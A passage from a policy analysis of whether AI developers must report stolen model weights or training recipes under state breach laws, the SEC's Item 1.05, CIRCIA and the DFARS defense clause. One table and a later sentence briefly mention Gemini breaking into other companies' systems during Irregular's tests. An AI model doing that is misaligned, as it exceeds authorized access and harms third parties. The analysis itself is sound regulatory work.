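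Kesari attributes the results in the second and third rows to regulators and credit agencies having more expertise and resources than the average consumer. The last row supports a narrower duty, but I would not rely on it, because an earlier study by Sullivan and Maniff, which Kesari discusses, found that exemptions for low-risk breaches increased identity theft.

Studies also disagree about whether state breach notification laws reduce breaches. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (2023), by Paul Vaaler and Brad Greenwood, found no fall in the number or size of breaches after states passed these laws, and no later fall in the misuse of data. Another comparison of the same kind found that companies had significantly fewer breaches once the laws were in force.

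It is also unclear how the laws would produce a benefit. One theory is that customers punish a company that admits to a breach. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, tested this on Home Depot, which lost 56 million card numbers in 2014. Over 20 weeks, they compared stores that had a competing Lowe's within three miles with stores that did not. They found no larger drop in sales at the stores near a Lowe's, where customers could easily shop elsewhere. The study covered only one retailer over a short period, and a business that trusts an AI developer with its confidential documents might react more strongly.

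People who are told about a breach don't reliably protect themselves either. Romanosky and colleagues cite a survey in which 44 percent of identity theft victims had ignored breach letters. The evidence that breach notification laws improve security is better. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues describe a study by Murciano-Goroff of about 214,000 companies. It found that after California passed its law, companies based there updated their web server software one to four weeks earlier than others.

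The finding about regulators is probably the most relevant of these to AI developers, because the theft of a training method leaves no consumers to warn. But that finding concerns identity theft, and an agency may have much less success against a foreign government that stole a training method.

### Small leaks and large losses

Whether breach laws require notice depends on the type of data taken, so a minor incident can require it when a much more serious one doesn't. If an intruder obtains one Californian's email address and password for an AI service, the developer has to notify that person, but it wouldn't have to notify anyone under these laws if the intruder stole the full design of its next model.

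A company doesn't always have to disclose a leak of customer email addresses. California's law doesn't cover email addresses alone, and the GDPR covers them but excuses notice if the risk is low. For example, the business contact details that Cathedral reached at Anthropic would not trigger California's law by themselves.

Still, the difference probably affects how companies behave. After an intrusion, a company's lawyers have to find out whether the intruder took customer data. If not, the company may have no legal reason to tell anyone, as at OpenAI in 2023. The difference also affects what the public knows. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse has collected more than 85,000 breach notifications since 2005, but nobody has a comparable record of stolen model designs.

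Supporters of narrow duties can reply that breach laws already serve their purpose, which is to warn people who can protect themselves. That is a good reason not to add design secrets to California's list, but a weaker reason not to require disclosure to investors or a government agency.

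## Second check: is the developer listed, and is the incident material to investors?

Design secrets contain little or no personal data, but they can be worth a great deal to shareholders. After a theft, a developer whose shares trade on a US exchange must therefore also check whether the incident is material, meaning there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The developer must publicly report a material cybersecurity incident under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form listed companies use to announce major events between regular financial reports.

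The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, adopted Item 1.05 in July 2023, and most listed companies have had to comply since December 18 of that year. The reporting requirement doesn't depend on the type of data taken, so the theft of a training recipe can require a report even if the file contains nobody's name.

### Which developers are listed

Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have been listed for many years. Anthropic came under Item 1.05 in November 2026. The SEC declared its registration statement effective on November 18 (Anthropic, 2026), and trading began on Nasdaq the next day.

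The first public version of that statement, Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), is dated October 26, the day the public learned of Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's systems. Item 1.05 did not yet apply, but the SEC expects companies to consider past incidents when they write a registration statement. A developer about to list should therefore not leave out a theft it knows to be material.

OpenAI appears to be still privately held, so it could lose its most valuable secrets today and owe no report under Item 1.05. xAI belongs to SpaceX, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* mentions that SpaceX had made its registration statement public by June 2026. Once such a statement takes effect, SpaceX has to judge whether a theft at xAI is material to investors in the whole company, which includes a rocket and satellite business.

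Foreign companies with US listings have a lighter duty. Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, has to tell American investors about a material incident only if it has already made the incident public elsewhere, for example under another country's rules.

A theft from an unlisted developer can still concern a listed company. If a thief copied OpenAI's weights from servers rented from Microsoft, Microsoft would have to decide whether the incident mattered to its own shareholders. The SEC (2023) explained in adopting the rule that when an incident happens on a supplier's systems, the duty to report it may fall on the supplier, the customer, both, or neither.

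### What counts as a cybersecurity incident

The SEC defines a cybersecurity incident as an "unauthorized occurrence", or a series of related ones, on or through a company's information systems. The occurrence must jeopardize the confidentiality, integrity or availability of those systems or the information in them. An occurrence can qualify even if it has not yet harmed the company.

Copying by an insider very probably counts. The definition does not mention insiders, but it covers an "unauthorized occurrence", which is broader than unauthorized access. If an employee is allowed to open a file but not take it home, copying it to a personal account is unauthorized. The SEC reads the phrase broadly enough to include accidents, such as a company exposing customer data by mistake.

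The definition also covers systems that a company uses but does not own. Banks and others asked the SEC to exempt suppliers' systems, but it refused because an exemption would let a company escape the rule by contracting out all of its computing. The SEC added the word "electronic" to make clear that paper records are not covered.

Most of the incidents described earlier happened at companies that were not listed at the time. Applying the definition as if they had been gives these results:

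| Incident | Would it count as a cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|
| Intrusion into OpenAI's discussion forum, 2023 | Yes. An outsider copied information from the company's own system. |
| Ding's copying of Google files | Very probably. Google allowed the access but not the copying, and a year of uploads would be one series. |
| Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's systems | Probably, since Anthropic used the outside software, unless its invitation to testers authorized the entry. |
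| Recorder in OpenAI's conference room | Doubtful. The device picked up speech, which is not information in an electronic system. |
| Gemini's break-ins during Irregular's tests | Probably not for Google, because the systems put at risk belonged to other companies. |
| Distillation through a public service | Unclear. The rival may break the terms of service, but it is debatable whether the model's answers expose anything confidential. |

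Even when an incident meets the definition, the company has to report it only if it is material.

### Deciding whether the incident is material

The SEC took its test of materiality from Supreme Court decisions on securities law and declined to write a special one for cybersecurity. It rejected some commenters' requests for a numerical threshold, such as a percentage of revenue, because a company can suffer serious harm to its reputation, customer relationships or competitiveness before anyone can measure it. Companies should resolve any doubt about how important the information is in favor of investors.

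Stolen intellectual property can meet this test, and the SEC used it as an example. A company can find the theft material before suffering any harm if it foresees that harm will follow as the information is sold to others. This is more generous to investors than a trigger that requires harm to have already occurred, such as the death or injury requirement in California's frontier AI law.

The company has to decide whether the incident is material "without unreasonable delay" after discovering it. The SEC first proposed "as soon as reasonably practicable", but companies objected that this would push them to judge too early. Unreasonable delay includes putting off a meeting of the board committee that makes the decision, or rewriting internal procedures to allow more time.

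An unfinished investigation is not a sufficient excuse for delaying the decision on whether an incident is material. The SEC says that if an intruder reaches a company's "crown jewels", the company may know enough to decide before the investigation ends. A developer's model weights and its next training recipe seem to qualify. A developer that knew someone had copied the recipe could hardly justify waiting months to find out who did it before deciding.

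### The deadline and the report

The company must file within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. Commenters proposed counting from when the company contained the attack, allowing 15 business days or 30 days, or deferring disclosure to the next quarterly report. The SEC rejected these proposals, reasoning that a company already has most of the information the form requires by the time it judges an incident material.

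Counting the four days from the company's decision avoids the problem in the Ding case, where Google could have dated its discovery to either December 8 or December 29. But a company that decides an incident is immaterial files nothing, and outsiders may never learn that there was a decision to make.

The report must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or reasonably likely material impact on the company. The company can leave out technical details that would hinder its response, and it can supply missing information later in an amended filing. For a stolen recipe, the company could probably just say in a few sentences that an intruder copied confidential research in a certain month and that it expects stronger competition. A government agency would learn little from this about which method the thief now has.

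The US Attorney General can delay a report that would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay can last up to 30 days, and the Attorney General can extend it by up to 30 more. In extraordinary circumstances, the Attorney General can add a final delay of up to 60 days, but only for national security. To delay the report beyond those 120 days, the company needs an order from the SEC.

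Theft by a foreign government is an obvious candidate for this delay. An ordinary criminal investigation does not qualify by itself, though it does under many state breach laws. A listed company in OpenAI's position after finding the recorder might not have qualified. But it could reasonably have spent the 13 days before the case became public working out whether it had lost anything important.

The SEC confirmed that Item 1.05 does not stop a company from privately alerting the government and similar companies as soon as it discovers an incident, without conceding that the incident is material. A listed developer could therefore call the FBI and its competitors' security teams on the first day, before disclosing the incident publicly.

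Companies can also report incidents voluntarily under Item 8.01 of the same form, which is for other events they think investors should know about and has no fixed deadline. Some companies had been using Item 1.05 for incidents that they said they expected to have no material impact. In May 2024, Erik Gerding, then head of the SEC division that oversees company filings, reminded them that Item 1.05 was for material incidents only. SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), a letter from the securities industry's trade association and four banking associations, cites this episode as evidence of confusion.

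### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic treats theft as a serious business risk in its prospectus. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the prospectus describes model weights as high-value targets for state-sponsored espionage. Anthropic also warns that outsiders have tried to copy, distill or reverse-engineer its models, including by sending systematic queries. If they succeed, competitors could launch similar products at lower cost and without Anthropic's safety controls.

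The company has already delayed the initial training of a new frontier model by more than a month to strengthen its protection against weight theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). A developer that accepts that delay while competing closely with rivals would have trouble arguing later that investors would not care about the theft of its weights.

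A company can also mislead investors by warning that something might happen when it already has. In October 2024 the SEC brought cases on this and related grounds against four companies that hackers had reached through software from SolarWinds, a maker of network tools. The SEC found that Unisys had described the risk of intrusions as hypothetical despite knowing of two, and that Mimecast had not told investors what kind of code the hackers took. All four settled and paid penalties without admitting the findings.

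These cases rested on older rules against misleading statements, which would survive a repeal of Item 1.05. Because the cases concern what a company has chosen to say, a developer that assures investors its design secrets are safe takes on more legal risk than one that says nothing.

### The same recipe at two companies

Suppose an intruder steals the same training recipe from two listed developers. Each has a model business worth $400 billion, and the theft is likely to reduce that value by $40 billion because rivals will catch up sooner. The first company only builds and sells models, so its shareholders lose 10 percent. The second is a conglomerate worth $4 trillion that also sells advertising, cloud computing and devices. Its shareholders lose 1 percent, and a share price can easily move that much on an ordinary day.

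The first company would almost certainly have to file, while the second could reasonably decide that it did not have to. The SEC accepts this, noting that the same incident may be reportable for some companies and not for others.

Something like the second case has probably happened already. Google learned the full extent of Ding's copying after December 29, 2023, when Item 1.05 had been in force for less than two weeks. The public first heard of the theft from the indictment in March 2024, so Alphabet evidently had not reported it under Item 1.05 by then. Given Alphabet's size, the decision not to report it was probably defensible.

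Percentages alone do not settle whether an incident is material, though, and investors could dispute both answers. The conglomerate's shareholders may regard AI as the main reason to own the shares. In June, Axios noted that Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, and a company that raises so much on the strength of its models cannot easily claim that their design is unimportant to investors.

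A stolen recipe may also matter less to the specialist than it first appears. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst's note from before the listing, attributes the company's advantage to Claude Code, its programming tool, which customers have built deep into their own systems. PitchBook estimates that leads on benchmarks have a half-life of six to 12 months, whereas the cost of switching to another supplier persists. A competitor with Anthropic's recipe would still have to win those customers over.

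The prospectus suggests otherwise. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the company's core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and notes Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. If that is right, a stolen method for doing so could be the company's most valuable asset. Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and nearly all of it presumably depends on having models that people want to pay for.

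The danger to the public is the same whichever company the recipe came from, because the thief can build the same model with it. The most dangerous thief may also do the least commercial harm. A foreign military that used the recipe in secret and never sold a product would take no customers from either company, so both might find the theft immaterial unless they expected a government inquiry or damage to their reputation. By contrast, an outage that stopped a developer's service for a week could well be material without making anyone less safe.

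### How much do companies report?

Few companies file under Item 1.05. SIFMA and the other associations report that these filings fell by more than half from 2024 to 2025. Since the SEC's reminder in May 2024, companies have made about 50 cybersecurity filings under Item 8.01.

The associations conclude that Item 1.05 is unnecessary because companies are willing to tell investors about incidents without it. However, companies may have followed the SEC's advice and moved immaterial incidents to the voluntary item, leaving Item 1.05 for material ones. Filing counts also cannot show how many material incidents companies did not disclose.

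In *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018), Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne compared attacks that companies had disclosed with attacks that companies had withheld and outsiders later revealed. Share values fell by about 3.6 percent in the month a withheld attack came to light, but by only about 0.7 percent for disclosed attacks. The researchers took this as a sign that managers withheld the more severe attacks. They also estimated that managers tended to disclose an attack only once investors already thought there was about a 40 percent chance it had happened.

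The larger fall may partly reflect investors punishing secrecy, as they wonder what else a company has hidden. The sample of withheld attacks also leaves out any that never came to light. The study predates Item 1.05, so it describes how companies behaved when they had more freedom to stay silent. The banking associations would like to return to roughly that situation.

The result suggests that voluntary disclosure is unreliable when design secrets are stolen. Investors notice when a website goes down or customers start getting fraudulent emails, but they have almost no way to suspect that someone copied a training method. By the study's logic, a developer's managers would feel little pressure to disclose that kind of theft.

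### The campaign to repeal Item 1.05

On May 22, 2025, the five associations asked the SEC to rescind Item 1.05, in a *Joint Petition for Rulemaking*. They repeated the request in their letter of April 10, 2026. Their main objection is that while an attack is still going on, a company may have to announce it. The announcement can alert the attackers, attract others, and take staff away from the response. The associations add that criminals have threatened to report victims to the SEC unless they pay a ransom.

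They also object that a company has to describe the incident publicly before it knows all the facts, and shareholders may sue over anything that turns out to be wrong. They think the Attorney General's power to delay disclosure is too narrow and complicated to help much, since the company has to explain the incident to federal agencies during the confusion of the first days.

The SEC had considered most of these objections in 2023. It answered that the report covers an incident's effects and leaves out details an attacker could use, and that some companies were already announcing attacks before containing them. It accepted that a report might still tip off an attacker, but judged that investors' need for timely information justified the risk. Delay also harms investors, because people who know about an attack can sell their shares to people who don't.

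In remarks quoted by Cooley PubCo (2023), Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, compared losing millions of files to losing a factory in a fire. Either loss could matter to investors, and Gensler thought more consistent reports would benefit them. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy accepts in *Landmark SEC Rule Requires Cybersecurity Risk and Incident Disclosures* that more openness may improve security, but warns against making companies announce attacks they have not yet contained.

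The objection about attacks in progress is strong for ransomware at a bank, but weaker for many thefts of design secrets, where the thief has already left with the files and there may be nothing to contain. It still applies if the intruder remains inside the network, or if the company suspects an employee and wants to watch them for a few more days.

Another part of the associations' argument fits AI developers poorly. Banks already must report cyber incidents confidentially under at least 10 federal requirements, by the associations' count, so the government would still hear about an attack if Item 1.05 were repealed. AI developers have no comparable set of supervisors, so repeal could remove the only mandatory report of a stolen training recipe.

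The associations have some support at the SEC. Commissioners Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda objected to the 2024 cases against SolarWinds' customers, and wrote that the agency should treat companies hit by cyberattacks as crime victims. The SEC also sued SolarWinds and its security chief in 2023. A judge dismissed most of that case in July 2024, and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025. The suit concerned statements made before Item 1.05 existed, so the duty to report is unchanged. But companies may reasonably conclude that the SEC is now less likely to punish a doubtful judgment about materiality.

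The SEC had not proposed to change Item 1.05 by September 1, 2026, judging by a lawyer's list of its pending plans, *A Summary of the SEC's Avalanche of Regulatory Proposals* (Haughey, 2026). A broader proposal on company disclosures that could take up the associations' request is still to come. For now, Item 1.05 remains in force for every listed developer.

One of the proposals on that list would make repeal worse for investors. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies publish financial reports every six months instead of every three, and file them up to 45 days after the period ends. On that schedule and without Item 1.05, a developer that discovered a theft in March, just after filing its annual report, might not have to mention it until August.

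## Third check: is the developer critical infrastructure under CIRCIA?

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) could cover both OpenAI, which has no public shareholders to tell about a stolen training recipe, and a listed conglomerate that may decide such a theft is immaterial. The act applies to private and listed companies alike, regardless of any effect on the share price. Companies would report in confidence to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. But they don't have to report until CISA's rule under the act takes effect, and in November 2026 the final version was still awaiting White House approval.

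### What the act settles

CIRCIA itself requires a covered company to report a covered incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. The company must also send an update if it later learns something substantially new or different.

Under CISA's April 2024 proposal, a company would have to report an incident once it reasonably believes that someone acted without lawful authority, even if it hasn't confirmed the cause. In the Ding case, Google might have had to file a short report in mid-December 2023, after it found the first uploads, and then an update when it discovered the full year of copying. Calling the FBI would not have excused it from reporting to CISA.

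If CISA suspects that a company has failed to report, it can request information, then issue a subpoena, then ask the Attorney General to enforce the subpoena in court. The government can also suspend a contractor or bar it from federal work. Knowingly making a false report is a crime, but the act sets no fine for failing to report. CISA is also unlikely to suspect an incident when a thief copies files and leaves. It would have had little reason to question OpenAI about the 2023 intrusion before newspapers reported it in July 2024.

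In return, the act protects companies that report. Reports are exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and nobody can sue a company for filing one. Filing does not waive trade-secret protection, which matters to a developer whose main loss in an incident is secret information. Regulators generally can't base an enforcement action on information they obtained only from a report. Voluntary reports get the same protections. However, CISA can give prosecutors and regulators information it obtains by subpoena, so a company that expects to be found out is better off reporting on time.

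Congress left it to CISA to define which companies the act covers and, above a minimum threshold, which incidents they must report.

### Where the rule stands

CISA published its proposal on April 4, 2024, and had 18 months to finish the rule. It missed that deadline in October 2025. In February 2026 it announced online town hall meetings for March and April to hear more from industry. A shutdown at the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, also caused scheduling problems, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026).

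The final rule went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and was still pending on November 10, as Mascellino reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. Other organizations may report voluntarily. On November 9, CISA introduced a more detailed form, which includes a question about whether an insider was involved.

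The final rule's text was not public at that point, so the 2024 proposal is the best available guide to how CIRCIA would treat an AI developer. The proposal has two tests, one for the company and one for the incident.

### Is an AI developer a covered entity?

A covered entity must belong to one of 16 critical infrastructure sectors, which the act takes from a 2013 presidential directive. The sectors include information technology but not AI. To decide who belongs to a sector, CISA relies on plans that government and industry wrote together around 2015. The plans were supposed to be updated every four years, but CISA acknowledged in 2024 that none had been.

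This leaves some doubt about AI developers, though probably not much. A company doesn't have to own critical infrastructure to be in a sector. The food and agriculture plan, for example, counts more than 935,000 restaurants and other food service establishments. CISA thinks the overwhelming majority of organizations belong to at least one sector, and gives law firms, advertising firms and think tanks as exceptions. A company that sells access to AI models over the internet seems to fit comfortably within the information technology sector. A laboratory that does research and sells nothing is harder to place.

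CIRCIA covers a company in a critical infrastructure sector only if the company also exceeds a size limit or meets one of the criteria for its sector.

The size limit is the one the Small Business Administration uses to define small companies. It varies by industry and is based on either revenue or number of employees. When CISA made its proposal, the limit for a software publisher was $47 million in annual revenue. Anthropic takes in hundreds of times that in a quarter, so its exact industry category would not matter. Any of the leading developers that sell their models would easily exceed the limit.

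A startup might fall below CISA's size threshold. Suppose a company with 50 researchers has raised several billion dollars and trained a frontier model but hasn't sold anything yet. It would be a small business by either revenue or headcount, so the size test wouldn't cover it, even though its training recipe might be worth as much as a large company's. California's frontier AI law would count it as a frontier developer because that law's threshold is based on computing power.

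The startup could still qualify under the criteria for its sector, which, as King & Spalding's *Department of Homeland Security Proposes Rule for Reporting of Cyber Incidents* explains, bring in certain small businesses. For information technology, the proposal includes:

- companies that knowingly provide technology products or services to the federal government
- developers of software that has special control over a computer or network, or that manages access to data
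- makers of hardware or software for industrial control systems
- companies that help run the internet's system of domain names

A company that only trains and sells models would most likely meet the first of these, by selling to a federal agency. The second is less clear. A file of model weights has no special control over anything, but a coding agent that runs commands on a customer's computer might count. The startup with no product would meet neither.

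None of the criteria mentions valuable research, but CISA considered it when explaining how it had weighed the factors that Congress listed, such as the likelihood that a foreign country will target a company. Its example was a company with "sensitive intellectual property" whose compromise could significantly damage national or economic security. In CISA's view, such a company could be a covered entity even if stealing that property would not help anyone disrupt critical infrastructure. The example describes a frontier developer well and shows that CISA believes it has the power to cover companies for this reason, but it does not add a criterion to the rule.

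### Does quiet copying count?

A covered company has to report a "substantial cyber incident", meaning one that leads to at least one of four kinds of impact. The impact must have actually happened, so a blocked break-in would not count.

| Impact | One of CISA's examples | Would the theft of a training recipe qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or network | An attack that encrypts a core business system | Probably, if the loss of confidentiality is substantial |
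| Serious impact on the safety and resiliency of operations | An incident that makes a release of hazardous chemicals significantly more likely | No |
| Disruption of business or industrial operations, or of goods and services | Ransomware that locks a company out of its industrial controls | No, unless the company has to shut down systems in response |
| Unauthorized access through a compromised supplier or hosting provider | A tampered software update that lets an intruder into business systems, even with no known theft of data | Yes, if the thief got in that way |

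For most thefts of design secrets, the answer therefore depends on the first row. Under the proposal, a loss of confidentiality can be substantial even if every system keeps working. CISA uses the National Institute of Standards and Technology's definition of confidentiality, which expressly includes protecting proprietary information. CISA adds that a large data breach, or any other "meaningful exfiltration of data", would typically be substantial, as would persistent access by an outsider.

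CISA's list of likely reportable incidents has an entry that fits even better. It covers anyone who deliberately takes "sensitive data" out of a company without permission and for a purpose the company has not approved, for example by copying it to a flash drive or an online storage account. Ding did something very close to this when he moved Google's files to a personal account. The entry suggests that exfiltration can be reportable even when an insider uses a valid login.

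However, CISA does not define "sensitive data", and none of its 15 examples of reportable and non-reportable incidents mentions intellectual property. A developer that wanted to stay silent could argue that the phrase means customer records. That argument would be weak, given how CISA defines confidentiality, but the developer is the first to judge whether an incident is reportable.

A better argument for not reporting would be that the theft was small. CISA says that whether a loss is substantial depends on factors such as the type, volume and sensitivity of the data and the number of people affected. Stolen model weights would rank high on volume and sensitivity. A stolen training method may fill only a few pages and affect no individuals directly, yet be among the company's most sensitive information. CISA does not say how to weigh these factors when they conflict. The 2023 intrusion into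 OpenAI's discussion forum would have raised this problem, since the hacker copied only what employees had written to each other.

The reporting threshold is lower for attacks that come through a supplier. Congress passed CIRCIA after hackers hid malicious code in SolarWinds' software updates and so reached many of its customers at once. CISA wants to know about every covered company that such an attack reaches, even if the harm to each is minor. A developer would therefore have to report an intruder who read its research messages through a compromised cloud provider, however small the loss. If the intruder read the same messages using an employee's stolen password, the developer would have to report only if the loss was substantial.

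Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's systems through outside business software might meet this fourth test, depending on whether the software or its provider was compromised. But Congress excluded incidents that someone causes in good faith at the specific request of the system's owner or operator. CISA says this covers bug bounty programs if the company gave permission beforehand. It also expects honest researchers to stop once they have demonstrated a flaw, so it thinks the exclusion will rarely be needed. Anthropic says Cathedral broke the program's rules. If so, the exclusion might not apply, and Anthropic would have had 72 hours to report.

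Some of the other incidents would probably fall outside the proposal. The recorder in OpenAI's conference room and distillation raise the same doubts as they do under the SEC's rule. When a developer's model breaks into another organization's systems, that organization has to report the incident if it is a covered entity, but the developer does not.

### Too many companies, or too few reports?

CISA estimated that its proposed rule would cover 316,244 entities, which would file 210,525 reports by the end of 2033. It put the total cost from 2023 to 2033 at $2.6 billion. Industry would pay $1.4 billion of that, or about $4,400 per entity over the period, and the federal government would pay the rest. The largest part of industry's share is the initial cost of reading and understanding the rule, followed by the cost of preserving records and then of filing reports.

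Companies objected strongly. *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, lists their main complaints: the proposal would cover too many companies, flood CISA with reports of minor incidents, ask victims for a lot of sensitive information, and do little to fit in with other reporting rules. Two other law firms made similar points soon after the proposal came out. Morrison Foerster's *CISA’s Very Broad Proposed Rule for “Critical Infrastructure” Entities* highlighted the range of companies covered, and Jenner & Block's *CISA Announces Proposed Cyber Incident Reporting Rule* criticized CISA for adding new duties without harmonizing them with existing ones.

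CISA had anticipated much of this, arguing that it needs many reports to spot a new method of attack early enough to warn other targets. Congress had already limited which incidents CISA could ask about, so covering few companies as well would leave it with too little information. CISA defended the size test with Verizon's 2023 survey, which found that organizations with more than 1,000 employees suffered 41 percent of the incidents in which the victim's size was known. Only about 0.1 percent of American companies with employees are that large. Big companies are also more likely to notice an intrusion and better able to report it while still dealing with it.

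Neither side was thinking mainly of AI developers. There are so few frontier developers that including them would hardly add to CISA's workload. CISA also does not need to cover 300,000 companies to learn about thefts of AI secrets, because it could cover only the owners of truly critical systems and add the few frontier developers by name.

The complaint about duplication is also weaker for AI developers. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* describes how one incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definitions. AI developers have no federal regulator of their own, though those with defense contracts may have to report to the Defense Department too. The proposal would excuse a company from reporting to CISA if it sends substantially similar information to another federal agency on a similar schedule, and that agency has an agreement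 with CISA. A report to California under its frontier AI law would not qualify, so a developer could owe both reports for the same theft.

How much of the proposal will survive is uncertain. CISA showed that it took the objections seriously by reopening the discussion in 2026, and Mascellino notes that the agency acknowledges many requests for a narrower scope in its regulatory agenda. White House national cyber director Sean Cairncross said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into making the final rule fit existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Wiley Rein pointed out in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* that companies had a last chance to press for changes during the White House review.

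These signs point to a narrower rule with more exceptions for companies that already report elsewhere. The exceptions would make little difference to a developer that has no other federal agency to report to, but a narrower scope could affect it greatly, depending on what CISA cuts.

### What would decide a theft of design secrets

If someone stole a developer's complete training recipe today, CIRCIA would not require a report. Under the 2024 proposal, a large developer that sells its models would probably have to tell CISA within 72 hours, whether the thief was an outsider or an employee. This would be a considerable change, because the breach-notification laws and the SEC's rule often wouldn't require the developer to report the same theft.

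That result depends first on the size test. If CISA drops it, as some commenters wanted, a frontier developer would be covered only if it met one of the criteria for its sector. It might then have to report a stolen recipe only because it also sold chatbots to a federal agency.

It depends equally on whether CISA keeps its broad reading of confidentiality. Congress set a minimum threshold for a reportable incident, which CISA may raise but not lower. To reduce minor reports, CISA could require more evidence of harm before a loss of confidentiality counts as substantial. That would reasonably screen out small data leaks at ordinary companies, but it could also exclude the theft of a training method, whose effects may not appear until a rival releases a better model a year later. CISA could avoid this by adding an example to the final rule stating that the theft of model weights or unpublished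 training methods is substantial even if no system stops working.

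## Fourth check: does the incident touch defense work?

While CIRCIA's final rule is pending, many defense contractors already have to report cyber incidents to the Defense Department (now also called the Department of War) within 72 hours. The duty comes from a standard contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024). DFARS, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement, is the department's rulebook for buying goods and services. A developer has this duty only if it has agreed to it in a contract or subcontract. The clause does not require public disclosure.

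The clause is meant to protect the military's information. It covers a developer's own design secrets mostly by accident, when they are on a computer system also used for defense work.

### What the clause covers

Covered defense information is unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires its holders to safeguard or restrict. One type is controlled technical information, which has a military or space use. The information must also be tied to the contract, meaning that either the department identified and supplied it, or the contractor collected, developed, used or stored it to do the work.

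A covered system is any unclassified system, run by or for the contractor, that processes, stores or transmits such information. Read literally, this definition covers such a system even if it holds only one restricted file.

DFARS *Subpart 204.73* requires the department's buyers to include the clause in every contract except those solely for off-the-shelf products. A developer that sells the Pentagon the same chatbot subscription it sells everyone else may therefore never have to accept the clause. Contractors must pass the clause on to subcontractors that will handle covered defense information, and must ensure that any outside cloud provider storing that information follows the same reporting rules.

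### Suspected copying is enough

The clause defines a cyber incident as actions taken through computer networks that compromise information or have an actual or potential adverse effect on a system or its contents. A compromise includes any violation of a system's security policy in which unauthorized copying or disclosure "may have occurred".

That wording suits thefts of design secrets. An intruder who copies a training recipe leaves the original in place, and the logs may record only that someone opened the folder. If a rule required proof of exfiltration, a developer with poor logs would have less to report than one with good logs, whereas this clause would require both to report.

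The definition can also cover insiders. If the files Linwei Ding took from Google had included covered defense information, moving them to a personal account would almost certainly have counted, even though Ding was allowed to open them. The recorder in OpenAI's conference room would not count, because it didn't work through a computer network.

After discovering an incident, the contractor must look for evidence of compromise and identify the affected computers, data and user accounts. It must also check other systems on its network that the intruder may have reached. The 72-hour deadline runs from discovery, so the contractor can't wait for this review to finish before reporting.

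The contractor must then keep relevant network traffic records and complete copies of the affected systems for at least 90 days after it files the report, so that the department has time to ask for them. The department can also demand access to equipment and further information for a forensic analysis. Government investigators can therefore judge for themselves who got in and what they took.

Some developers may find this uncomfortable, because the images would include any model weights or training recipes on an affected server. The government must protect a contractor's trade secrets from unauthorized release, but it may share what it learns with counterintelligence and law enforcement agencies, and with other organizations that the incident may affect. It may use the report for any "lawful Government purpose", subject to other legal limits. But the department must not treat a report, by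 itself, as evidence of poor security.

The clause remains in effect after this year's changes to defense contracting. In July, the Department of War (2026) suspended the next phase of its program for certifying contractors' security, but kept the clause's basic security requirements. JD Supra's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR 'Overhaul'* lists the clause as unchanged.

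### Is a model covered defense information?

The weights and training recipe of an ordinary commercial model are probably not covered defense information. The developer made the model for customers in general, and the department did not supply it. One could argue that the developer "uses" the model to perform a defense contract, which would tie it to the contract. But government rules must also restrict the information, and a company's own secrecy policy doesn't qualify.

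The case is stronger for a version tuned for the military, because the developer creates it to perform the contract. Much depends on the information used to tune it. The Intercept sued for records of the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and obtained more than 400 pages. According to its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), the agreements let the companies receive test datasets for military uses and briefings on missions and threats. Any of this material that is unclassified but restricted would be covered defense information. Weights fine-tuned on that material might be too, if the model has memorized any of it.

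A product's military label doesn't settle whether an incident touches defense work. In August 2026 the department added ChatGPT Mil to GenAI.mil, its portal for AI tools, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*. The product is for unclassified planning, policy, logistics and administration. A developer can tailor a product like this by changing its features without changing the weights. Documents that military staff upload could well be covered defense information, but using the model for routine administrative work would not make its weights covered defense information.

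Some military versions of a model could be more dangerous if stolen than the public version. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document that called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the document was an early draft and that it rejected the wording.

A tuned model gets most of its abilities from the commercial model it is built on, so a thief would gain much the same from stealing either. Yet the developer might have to tell the Pentagon within 72 hours if the tuned model is stolen, but not have to tell it at all if the commercial model is.

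### When both sit on one network

Suppose a developer keeps a restricted military dataset and the training recipe for its next commercial model on the same server. An intruder copies only the recipe. The developer must still report the incident, because the dataset makes the server a covered system and the incident affected that system. If the developer had kept the dataset on a separate system that the intruder never reached, it would not have to report the same theft.

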